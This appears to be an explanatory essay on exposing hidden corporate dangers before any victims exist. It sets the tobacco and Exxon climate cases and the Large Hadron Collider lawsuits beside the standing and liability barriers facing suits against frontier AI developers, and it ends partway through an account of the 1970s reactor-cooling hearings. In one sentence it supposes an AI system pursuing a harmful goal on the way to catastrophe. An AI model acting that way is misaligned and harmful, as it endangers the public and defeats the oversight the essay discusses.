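# Exposing dangerous corporate conduct before there are victims: from tobacco and oil to advanced AI

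## How were tobacco and oil companies exposed?

Societies have usually learned that a company was hiding a danger only after the danger had begun to hurt people. Smokers died, statisticians counted the deaths, families sued, and judges made the cigarette companies open their files. The oil companies' case moved more slowly, but researchers could compare the recorded warming with what the companies' own scientists had forecast. Many AI researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, fear that advanced AI could cause a kind of disaster that has never happened before, with no earlier deaths to count, no series of measurements, and no plaintiff who has already suffered the same injury. If they are right, can anyone expose a company's dangerous conduct before there are victims, and how?

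The companies at issue are frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A catastrophe is an event, or a set of linked events, that causes mass deaths or losses too large for the responsible company to pay. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit, chiefly in the United States, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most of what the public knows about the inner workings of the cigarette companies came out through discovery, which normally begins only once somebody has an injury to sue over.

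### The death statistics

In England and Wales, yearly deaths that doctors attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some physicians thought better diagnosis explained the rise. Others suspected car exhaust, dust from newly tarred roads, or tobacco. In 1947, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, both smokers who worked on medical statistics in London, set out to find the cause. Doll expected it to have something to do with cars.

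Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, used a case-control design, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients. Four interviewers questioned 709 people with lung cancer and, for each, a patient without cancer of the same sex and five-year age group, nearly always in the same hospital. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 without cancer. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tries. Doll and Hill estimated that the risk of lung cancer, compared with a non-smoker's, was 6 times as high for someone who smoked 3 cigarettes a day, 19 times for 10 a day, 26 times for 20, 49 times for 35 and 65 times for 60. They called the assumptions behind these figures speculative. To estimate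 how many Londoners smoked each amount, they had treated their Greater London patients without lung cancer as typical of the city.

Interviewers could have pressed the lung-cancer patients harder about smoking, but evidence from 209 misdiagnosed patients ruled this out. The interviewers had believed these patients had lung cancer, yet the patients' smoking histories resembled those of the other patients without the disease, not those of the true cases.

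Even so, the result changed little at first. Doll (2000), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, recalled that most of the senior clinicians and cancer researchers advising the Ministry of Health did not believe smoking was the cause, and that they advised against publicising the findings for fear of scaring people. He and Hill decided to gather a different type of evidence through a cohort study. In such a study, researchers record the habits of healthy people and then wait to see who dies, so patients' memories cannot distort the answer. In 1951 they wrote to 60,000 British doctors, got about 40,000 replies, and had the national registrar tell them of each death. Within two and a half years, lung-cancer deaths were concentrated among the cigarette smokers, most of all the heaviest. The study continued for half a century. Doll, Peto and colleagues (2005), in *Mortality from cancer in relation to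 smoking*, reported 16.9 lung-cancer deaths a year per 100,000 among men who had never smoked, 249.0 among current cigarette smokers (about 15 times the non-smokers' rate) and 415.2 among those who smoked 25 or more a day (about 25 times).

The Royal College of Physicians reported in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General did so in 1964 after a review of more than 7,000 articles. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) estimates that up to 50 years can pass between a generation taking up cigarettes and the full count of its deaths. The lung-cancer death rate among American men did not peak until after 1990. The paper also describes how the industry used this delay. When an American study of a million people found no raised risk in women, most of whom had not started smoking in early adolescence, the companies cited the result as evidence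 that smoking did not cause disease.

### Forty years of lost lawsuits

Epidemiological research established that cigarettes killed people, but it did not show what the manufacturers knew, and for decades smokers could lose in court without that evidence. In January 1954 the American companies responded to the research with *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They denied that anyone had proved a link and promised to pay for research. Smokers began to sue the same year. In 1960 a Miami jury found that Lucky Strikes had caused Edwin Green's lung cancer but decided against his family because it also found that the manufacturer could not have foreseen the danger.

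The companies also made it ruinously expensive to sue them. *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025) quotes an R.J. Reynolds insider saying that the company had won by making its opponents spend all their money. By 1994 smokers and their families had filed some 800 claims. Juries had found for the plaintiffs in two, and appeal courts had overturned both verdicts.

One of those verdicts came in the case of Rose Cipollone, a lifelong smoker from New Jersey who sued in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. In 1988 a federal jury awarded her widower, Antonio, $400,000, the first damages any jury had awarded against a cigarette maker over a smoker's death. An appeals court set the award aside in 1990, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that federal labelling law barred some, but not all, of the family's claims. The family then dropped the case without collecting any money. But to get the case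 to a jury, their lawyers had forced the first large release of internal tobacco papers, and Wietlispach writes that lawyers in later, more successful suits built on what that discovery had turned up.

The next batch of papers was stolen, and it too came to light because of the failed lawsuits. Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool, had hired a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, to sort and classify its old files to help it defend itself against smokers' lawsuits. A paralegal on that project, Merrell Williams, smuggled out copies of about 4,000 pages between 1988 and 1992. In the spring of 1994 the papers reached Congress, the press and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. They included a 1963 memo in which the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Weeks before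 the papers became public, seven tobacco executives had sworn to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson asked the California courts to make the university return the papers, but lost. The university's library put them online in July 1995.

### The states' medical bills

Individual smokers kept losing their lawsuits against tobacco companies, partly because juries thought they had chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on behalf of the state, which had paid to treat poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. Other states followed with their own lawsuits.

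The states used epidemiology to calculate what smoking had cost them. Their experts used national surveys of medical spending to compare the costs of smokers with those of otherwise similar non-smokers, then applied the difference to the people on a state's own rolls. This method did not require proof that a particular cigarette had caused a particular tumour. In Minnesota, the state and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield sued together in August 1994 and put their smoking-related spending at about $1.77 billion. Such an estimate is possible only after thousands of people have had the disease and a payer has kept records of the bills.

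Minnesota also pursued the companies' files more aggressively than any other plaintiff. Its lawyers obtained about 35 million pages, which the companies had to place in two depositories, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England. The companies withheld about 39,000 other documents, claiming attorney-client privilege. The trial judge held that the privilege did not protect documents used to further a fraud, and in April 1998 the US Supreme Court refused to block their release. The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. The companies agreed to pay the state about $6.1 billion over 25 years, to pay Blue Cross another $469 million, and to keep the depositories open to the public.

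By then Mississippi, Florida and Texas had settled as well. The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998 with the four largest cigarette companies, which promised to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue paying indefinitely after that. Wietlispach puts the total so far at $201 billion, though he mistakenly attributes the deal to all fifty states. The agreement also shut down the industry's lobbying and research bodies, banned billboards and cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, and required the companies to post on public websites the documents they had handed over in the lawsuits.

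The federal government acted last, when the Justice Department sued in 1999 under a racketeering law written to combat organised crime. On 17 August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in a 1,683-page opinion that the companies had conspired for half a century to deceive the public about the health effects of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed safety of "light" cigarettes. She based most of her findings on the companies' own documents. She awarded no damages. An appeals court had decided in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only remedies against future violations, which ruled out the government's demand for $280 billion in past profits. The companies had to publish corrective statements, but their appeals over the wording delayed these until November 2017.

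Individual smokers also benefited, though late. Willie Evans sued Lorillard over the death of his mother, who had started smoking Newports at thirteen, and could show the jury the company's own evidence about recruiting young smokers. Wietlispach recounts that the jury awarded $152 million and that Lorillard settled for $79 million while the case was on appeal.

*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, a June 2026 article in The Next Web prompted partly by two jury verdicts against social-media companies that spring, says the tobacco plaintiffs won by proving that the industry had known the risks and suppressed the evidence, rather than by proving that smoking was dangerous, which science had settled by then. This is a fair account of the 1990s, but it leaves out what made it possible to prove what the companies knew. Lawyers could demand the companies' files because they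 represented people with tumours and states with medical bills, and the files were damning because independent research had already shown that the companies' private view was correct.

### Exxon's projections

Reporters learned what Exxon had known about global warming from interviews with former employees and from archived papers, which no court had ordered the company to produce. *InsideClimate News* began a series on the subject in September 2015, and a team from Columbia University's journalism school published its own findings in the *Los Angeles Times* the following month. The archives included a collection of company papers at the University of Texas at Austin and the files of Exxon's Canadian affiliate in a Calgary museum. The papers showed that an Exxon scientist, James Black, had briefed top managers on the greenhouse effect in July 1977, and that Exxon had equipped a supertanker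 to measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air. Exxon replied that the reporters had quoted selectively and that its scientists had published their work openly.

That reply is partly fair, because a company that publishes in scientific journals is not hiding its science in the way Brown & Williamson hid Yeaman's memo. Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, therefore compared what the company had told different audiences, across 187 documents. About 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers that took a position accepted that humans were warming the climate. Only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the press did, and 81% expressed doubt.

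In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested whether the company's scientists had been right. They collected the temperature projections that the scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003, converted the graphs into numbers, and compared each projected rate of warming with the rate later observed. Because a forecast can miss simply by assuming the wrong emissions, they ran a second comparison that allowed for the difference between assumed and actual emissions. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the projections were accurate. The projections averaged about 0.20°C of warming per decade, in line with independent academic and government models of the time.

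The paper also gives each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no change in temperature. The company's models averaged about 72%. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

These percentages could be calculated only after meteorologists had measured decades of warming. In 1982, an outsider with a copy of Exxon's graphs could have shown that its scientists expected warming, but nobody could have shown that they were right. A company in that position can always say that the forecast was one uncertain opinion among many.

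### Where the climate suits stand

The 2015 stories set off investigations and then a wave of local lawsuits modelled on the tobacco cases. One investigation, in New York, led to a securities case that Exxon won in 2019. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018, seeking money for the cost of fires, floods and heat. Their claims rest partly on public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares, such as health or safety. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025. The companies took it to the US Supreme Court, which heard argument on 5 October 2026.

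The companies and the Trump administration argue that only federal law governs pollution across state lines. Boulder answers that it is suing over deceptive marketing and is not trying to regulate emissions. Justice Elena Kagan, according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026), called the oil suits "Chapter 3" after tobacco and opioids and asked why federal law should block this one when it had not blocked the others. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took the companies' side, repeatedly citing four of the Court's decisions, going back to 1972, as proof that interstate pollution belongs to federal law, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. Justice Samuel Alito has withdrawn from the case, so the Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place.

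National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder Brings Future of State Climate Litigation Before Supreme Court* (2026) counts roughly two dozen municipalities and nine states with similar claims. Other courts have split on these suits. Hawaii's high court allowed Honolulu's to proceed, while Maryland's dismissed three in 2026 and a federal appeals court had earlier dismissed New York City's. No jury has heard any of Boulder's evidence in the eight years since it filed, and the Supreme Court's ruling is months away. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) notes that a very broad ruling could hamper more than two dozen similar cases.

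### What these routes needed

The efforts to expose both industries relied on counts of victims or losses. The tobacco plaintiffs had stronger evidence, because a heavy smoker's risk of lung cancer was so many times a non-smoker's that almost no other explanation was plausible. Boulder has repair bills, but it must still connect them to two of the many companies that sold fuel. Judges who have dismissed such suits have emphasized that the emissions spread worldwide.

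Both cases also needed data that people had begun collecting for other reasons. Britain's registrar was recording causes of death long before anyone suspected cigarettes, and weather stations had logged temperatures well before the idea of suing oil companies arose. The registrar supplied Doll and Hill with the records of deaths in their cohort, which partly explains how a two-man project could challenge the tobacco industry.

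A lawsuit needed a plaintiff with a real injury to reach discovery, but it could be useful even if the plaintiff lost, as Cipollone showed. The defendants also had to be able to pay. The states accepted yearly instalments that rise and fall with cigarette sales, which worked because the companies stayed in business and kept selling cigarettes. If the companies had owed more than they were worth, the states would have been dividing up what was left in bankruptcy.

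Both cases also took decades. Doll and Hill published in 1950, and the Master Settlement Agreement came 48 years later. Jha estimates that smoking killed about 41 million people in the United States, Britain and Canada between 1960 and 2020. Exxon's managers heard Black's briefing in 1977, and the public learned of it 38 years later.

If a frontier AI developer's systems caused a catastrophe, victims could be counted and could sue only afterwards, and the developer might not have enough money to pay them. No one could have checked its private forecasts against a trend beforehand. The developer would probably have internal records, as the tobacco companies did. But Yeaman's memo stayed in Brown & Williamson's files for three decades, and it came out because smokers had sued and a paralegal was sorting the papers for the defence.

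## Can a court hear a case about a disaster that has not happened?

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff must first show standing, which requires an actual or sufficiently imminent injury of their own. Rose Cipollone could sue a cigarette maker because she had lung cancer. A person who fears that a frontier AI developer will cause a catastrophe has no comparable injury to show. If a plaintiff lacks standing, the judge dismisses the suit, usually before discovery, without deciding whether the danger is real.

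### How close the harm must be

Under the modern test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must have a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, trace it to the defendant's conduct, and show that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. In that case, a conservation group challenged a rule that let federal agencies support projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials. Two of its members had seen the habitats of crocodiles, elephants and leopards in Egypt and Sri Lanka, and said they hoped to go back some day. The Court found this too vague because neither had bought a ticket or set a date.

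In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test strictly. Lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups had challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, because they often spoke to people the government was likely to target. The majority wrote that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that five things would have to happen first. Officials would have to pick one of the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another power, win approval from the surveillance court, succeed in the interception, and catch a plaintiff in the conversation. Some plaintiffs had already paid to travel so that they could talk in person, but the Court refused to count these costs because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money to avoid a feared harm.

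A suit over an AI catastrophe would depend on a chain of events at least as long. The developer would have to build a system capable of great harm. The system would have to pursue a harmful goal, or someone would have to misuse it. The developer's safeguards and everyone else's defences would have to fail, and the disaster would have to reach the plaintiff.

The *Clapper* plaintiffs also lacked proof because the government held it. Just over three months after they lost, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. One was an order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, sued over this programme, which was separate from the one in *Clapper*. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that it had standing because the government was clearly collecting its records.

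The Supreme Court has since stated the test less strictly. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), an anti-abortion group wanted to challenge an Ohio law against false campaign statements before being prosecuted under it. The Court unanimously let the case proceed and wrote that a "substantial risk" of injury could be enough. But the group had strong evidence of that risk, because an Ohio election panel had already found probable cause against it over the same kind of statement, and the group planned to repeat the statement.

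No court has said what percentage makes a risk substantial, and a tiny risk has sometimes been enough to sue. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide because the group's expert calculated that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would get skin cancer as a result. Three years later, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reject the argument that a group with 700,000 members was statistically bound to include someone a Forest Service rule would hurt. Mank (2010) expected the ruling to matter most in the western states, where the appeals court had been more generous to such plaintiffs, and argued that judges should instead ask whether the plaintiff faces a "realistic threat". Even under the 2006 approach, a plaintiff needs a calculated rate of harm. Scientists could calculate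 one for skin cancer because they had measured how ultraviolet light causes it, but researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are personal judgments that differ enormously.

A court can hear a case before anyone has been harmed if the plaintiff has evidence for each step that would lead to the harm. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), farmers who grew ordinary alfalfa had standing to seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) against the spread of a genetically engineered variety. They could show that growers were already planting the new seed in all the main seed-producing areas, that bees carry alfalfa pollen at least two to ten miles, and that their farms were well within that range.

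Whether a court can hear such a case also depends on the remedy sought. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The 1,853 people whose reports it had sent to outside businesses could claim damages. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside had seen their files. The majority gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. She has nothing to sue for, although she faced a risk. A person who faces a future harm may ask for an injunction to prevent it if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". The risk of an AI catastrophe alone therefore cannot support a claim for damages in federal court, but it might support a request to stop the dangerous conduct. The justices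 left open whether the distress of knowing about a danger could itself count as an injury.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rule. The law firm BCLP's paper *TransUnion v. Ramirez* suggests that plaintiffs without injuries might take their class actions there instead.

### Exposure without illness

A plaintiff who gets past standing still needs a legal claim, and negligence, the usual claim against a careless company, requires an injury. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Metro-North Commuter Railroad v. Buckley* (1997). Michael Buckley, a pipefitter, spent about an hour each working day for three years stripping insulation from pipes in the tunnels around Grand Central Terminal, which covered him in asbestos dust. The railroad admitted negligence. Buckley had no disease, but his experts put his added risk of dying from an asbestos-related illness at between 1%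 and 5%. He wanted damages for his fear and a sum to pay for regular check-ups. The Court refused both. Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that tens of millions of people might have had similar exposure, and that claims by the healthy could use up money the sick would need.

That case concerned a federal law for railroad workers, but some state courts let healthy people recover the cost of medical monitoring, meaning tests that would catch a disease early. In 1987 New Jersey's highest court upheld a medical monitoring award of about $8.2 million to residents whose wells a town landfill had polluted. In two nearly identical suits, long-term Marlboro smokers without cancer asked courts in Massachusetts and New York to make Philip Morris pay for lung scans. Massachusetts recognised the claim in 2009, but New York rejected it in 2013.

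The exception would be of little use to someone worried about an AI catastrophe, because monitoring claims require a known hazard that has reached a particular person and a test that can detect the early stages of harm. Buckley had more to support his claim than that person would have, since his employer had admitted fault, the substance had been on his skin, and his risk had been estimated as a percentage.

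### Proving fault with no earlier cases

Once an AI system has hurt somebody, standing is no longer an obstacle, but the plaintiff must show that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused the injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on the liability of companies that build general-purpose models. Nobody knows, for example, which injuries judges would treat as foreseeable, and a company is usually not liable for harm it could not have foreseen.

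People suing AI developers may find it easier to prove that harm was foreseeable than early smokers did. Edwin Green's family lost in 1960 because the jury thought the manufacturer could not have known of the danger. AI developers have publicly acknowledged that people might misuse their systems to do serious harm, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect those statements to help plaintiffs.

Causation looks harder to prove. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or which company developed it. Several companies may have handled the system between its developer and the thief, and a judge may decide that the thief's crime breaks the causal link between the developer and the loss. American courts have divided over this question in suits against gun makers. Tobacco lawyers could cite Doll's death rates for smokers, but nobody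 can calculate a rate for a kind of accident that has never happened.

The plaintiff would not have to prove fault if a court imposed strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They could extend it to frontier AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are generally reluctant to add new activities.

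### When the defendant cannot pay

After a catastrophe with thousands of deaths and an obvious cause, plaintiffs might easily win their lawsuits but be unable to collect the damages. A company that cannot pay the damages a court might award is judgment-proof, and any damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

Suppose a developer has $200 billion that its creditors could seize, and its system causes $1 trillion in losses. If all the victims sue and win, they receive 20 cents for each dollar they lost. The shortfall also weakens the company's incentive to prevent the disaster. If the chance of the disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion for the public but only $200 million for the company. A $500 million safeguard that removed the risk would save the public more than it cost, but a company that cared only about money would not buy it. If the possible loss were $10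 trillion, the public's expected loss would rise to $10 billion, while the company's would still be $200 million.

A company's stock market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect. Much of an AI developer's value lies in investors' hopes of future profit, which a catastrophe would probably destroy. Judges have also sometimes limited a company's liability for very large harms because they thought an enormous bill unfair, and after a catastrophe the courts might not be working. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues against van der Merwe and colleagues that AI governance should rely more on liability than on regulation, but he accepts that nobody could enforce an award after a disaster on that scale. He would make the company pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

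*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) points out that American common law awards nothing for death itself. Statutes let grieving relatives sue, and an estate can claim for pain the victim felt before dying, but a company that instantly kills a person with no family may owe nothing. A disaster that killed whole families would leave no relatives to sue.

### The suits to stop the Large Hadron Collider

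People have already asked judges to prevent the end of the world. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish citizen, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider before it started. The collider is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets under the French-Swiss border, where the European laboratory CERN smashes subatomic particles together. Wagner and Sancho claimed that the collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, a "strangelet" that would convert the planet into exotic matter, or a magnetic particle that would set off a runaway reaction.

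The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008) needed an American law that applied to a European machine. They chose the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of "major Federal actions". Chief Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September because the American role was too small to count as one. The United States had given $531 million, less than a tenth of the $5.84 billion construction cost, and courts had already held that 10% was too little. It also had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor did not rule on standing or on the physics. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged to the political process.

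Wagner appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (August 2010), three judges ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that the American government had not built the collider and could not stop it, and that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Even overwhelming evidence of danger would not have solved the last two problems.

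Suits in Europe also failed. A Swiss court dismissed one because a treaty protects CERN from legal process there. The European Court of Human Rights refused emergency measures in an e-mail that gave no reasons. In February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a woman's complaint that her government should have used its CERN membership to intervene. The judges held that however large the feared disaster, she had to explain how the experiment could cause it, and that a general distrust of physics was not enough.

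Someone suing over AI would at least have a defendant, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies with no treaty immunity, and a court could order them to stop. Environmental law would probably not help, because a private company training a model with its own money is not normally taking federal action. When the government runs the risky project, judges can rule on the merits. According to ELR's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012), a case summary from the Environmental Law Reporter, the appeals court that had dismissed Wagner's suit examined how the Energy Department had assessed the threat of terrorists attacking a planned germ laboratory in California or stealing from it. The court found that the department had taken the "hard look" that the law demanded, though the law does not require agencies to avoid the dangers they examine.

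### Weighing a small chance of total loss

Johnson, a law professor, wrote his article because no court had decided what a judge should do if a case like Wagner's reached the merits. He named artificial intelligence among the technologies that might raise the question next.

He concedes that American judges seldom forbid conduct merely because it is careless, and that they are much more comfortable deciding what the law is than predicting facts. Regulators and the police also usually deal with the danger first. If a drunk neighbour fires a gun near children, for example, the police can step in without an injunction. But he found a precedent in *Harris Stanley Coal & Land Co. v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway* (1946), in which a Kentucky railroad wanted to stop a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. Experts split evenly on the danger. The trial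 judge refused because a landslide was unlikely to happen just as a train was passing. The appeals court agreed that a disaster was unlikely but reversed the decision, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

Those judges could picture a landslide and hear engineers describe the slope, but a judge deciding the collider case would need a view on theoretical physics. Under one common test for a preliminary injunction, which freezes matters until trial, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardship tips "sharply" the plaintiff's way. The destruction of the planet outweighs a delay to an experiment, so the decision depends on whether the questions are serious, and the judge cannot check the equations. Johnson may make even this test look too easy to meet. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme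 Court held that a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible.

Expert witnesses do not solve the problem, because judges screen scientific testimony partly by asking whether anyone can test the theory and whether other scientists in the field accept it. The only decisive test of the theory that a collider could create a black hole and destroy the Earth would be to run the collider. The physicists whose acceptance would count also wanted to run it.

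Cost-benefit arithmetic also fails. Judges sometimes assess carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which a company should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Johnson first treated the end of the world as an infinite loss. He reasoned that the expected loss is then zero if P is exactly zero, but infinite if P is one in a trillion. The main safety paper concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which is consistent with either value of P.

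Johnson got equally unstable answers with finite numbers. Richard Posner, a federal judge, had calculated whether an older American collider on Long Island was worth running. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion, its costs at $1.7 billion, the chance of catastrophe at one in ten million a year for ten years, and the cost of human extinction at $500 trillion after discounting. That makes the expected loss from extinction $500 million and leaves the project $100 million short of breaking even. Johnson raised the benefits to $3.0 billion, cut Posner's value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling to account for future generations, but restoring it still leaves a gain of about $950 million. When he instead valued a life at $5 million, a figure economists derive from the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs, extinction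 cost $30 quadrillion. At Posner's odds, that is an expected loss of $30 billion, many times the benefits.

Johnson therefore proposed that judges assess the people who vouch for safety. Judges would ask how new and unsettled the underlying theory is, how likely the calculations are to contain errors, whether the group discourages dissent, and whether the assessors stand to gain. Courts are used to such questions and can order discovery to answer them. He cites the investigators of the 2003 *Columbia* space-shuttle disaster, who blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the heat shield. CERN did badly on this test. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black-hole danger had ties to the laboratory, and a physicist who objected publicly risked his career. Johnson also reports that a safety study for the Long Island collider treated a one-in-5,000 bound on the chance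 of destroying the Earth as comfortable.

Johnson's approach is the most practical one available, and it would suit a case about a company that grades the safety of its own AI systems. But it only helps a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, and an assurance from biased people can still be true. Johnson thought the odds of a disaster were very slight, but his review of the assessors was "unpromising for CERN". A judge relying on that review alone could have halted a safe machine.

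### Why judges keep the barriers

The collider was safe, as far as anyone can tell. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, noted that it had already reached half its full energy by that September. It has since run for years at close to full energy, and it found the Higgs boson in 2012. Johnson warned that running without incident could not strictly prove the collider safe, because in some scenarios a tiny black hole would grow unnoticed for a long time. Physicists argued more convincingly that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and much denser stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. An injunction in 2008 would have delayed one of the largest experiments in history because of a mistaken theory. Wagner's opponents included the Nobel laureates Sheldon Glashow and Frank Wilczek. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), the advocacy group that filed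 their brief on appeal, called his claim "purely speculative".

The justices also gave a constitutional reason in *Clapper*, writing that standing keeps courts from taking over the work of elected officials. If any alarmed citizen could make a judge decide whether a technology is too dangerous, a rival company or a crank could do the same with any technology too complicated for a judge to follow. Johnson accepts this and fears that frivolous objectors would manipulate the courts. But he also worries that if courts stay out, scientists will answer to nobody for their collective judgments about safety.

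The barriers have a drawback even when the fear is wrong. No judge examined the physics in Wagner's case, so the dismissals did not establish whether the collider was safe, and a plaintiff with a sound warning could have received the same three-page ruling. AI developers also have no natural record like billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions to cite as evidence of safety.

### What can be done before the harm

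Nobody can win compensation for a catastrophe before it happens, because there is no loss to measure and no victim to pay. For the same reason, there can be no mass settlement like the 1998 tobacco agreement, in which the states could bargain because they had years of hospital bills.

An injunction is difficult but possible, and in 2026 states and campaigners began asking courts to restrain AI development. The plaintiff would need a legal right that the developer was about to violate, under a statute or general law such as public nuisance. A safety law with binding limits would make this much easier, since a judge would only have to decide whether the company had broken it. The plaintiff would also need evidence that a particular system poses an imminent danger, with each step supported as the alfalfa farmers supported theirs. Much of that evidence is in the developers' own files, and a plaintiff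 normally gets discovery only after the judge has refused to dismiss the case.

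## Has a company ever been caught before anyone was hurt?

In the United States, regulators and outside scientists have exposed a few organisations that were hiding a danger before it injured anyone. Some relied on laws that punish false statements to a regulator, whether or not an accident follows. Others relied on a licensing system that let ordinary citizens demand a hearing.

### The reactor-cooling hearings

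In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. If a pipe broke in a large reactor, an emergency system had to flood the core with water within a minute or so, or the fuel would start to melt and could burn through the building. The AEC based its confidence in these systems almost entirely on simplified computer calculations. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested one on a small model, and steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe.

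Outsiders made this a public issue. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a sympathetic account from 1974, follows Daniel Ford, a recent economics graduate at Harvard. In 1971 he noticed that the public had thirty days to request a hearing on a new reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. He took the matter to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, and began working with Henry Kendall, one of its physicists. A citizens' group in Chicago told them about the Idaho tests, and they announced the results at a press conference that July. By then the AEC had adopted interim safety rules that every existing reactor could meet. When a licensing board in New York questioned those rules, the AEC decided to settle the matter in one national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

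According to Ford and Kendall (1974), sixty citizens' groups, four reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities took part in the hearing, and the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The groups could cross-examine witnesses but could not subpoena documents or people. The AEC at first refused to hand over internal papers, but when threatened with a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the staff memos that the groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, had demanded. Other papers arrived in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of hints for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

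The memos showed that the agency's own specialists had objected to the rules. Four weeks before the AEC adopted them, Morris Rosen, who headed the branch that assessed safety systems, and his deputy, Robert Colmar, had warned that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to license reactors. Colmar told the hearing that the rules were "a triumph of hope over reason". Cherry asked if any of the officials who had drafted the rules could not personally support the official testimony, and G. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. The group's chairman disagreed with Lauben but admitted that Lauben understood the point better than he did. A metallurgist from Oak Ridge National Laboratory read out the names of 28 colleagues who shared his doubts. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development, insisted that the rules were adequate but could not name one document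 he had consulted in writing his testimony.

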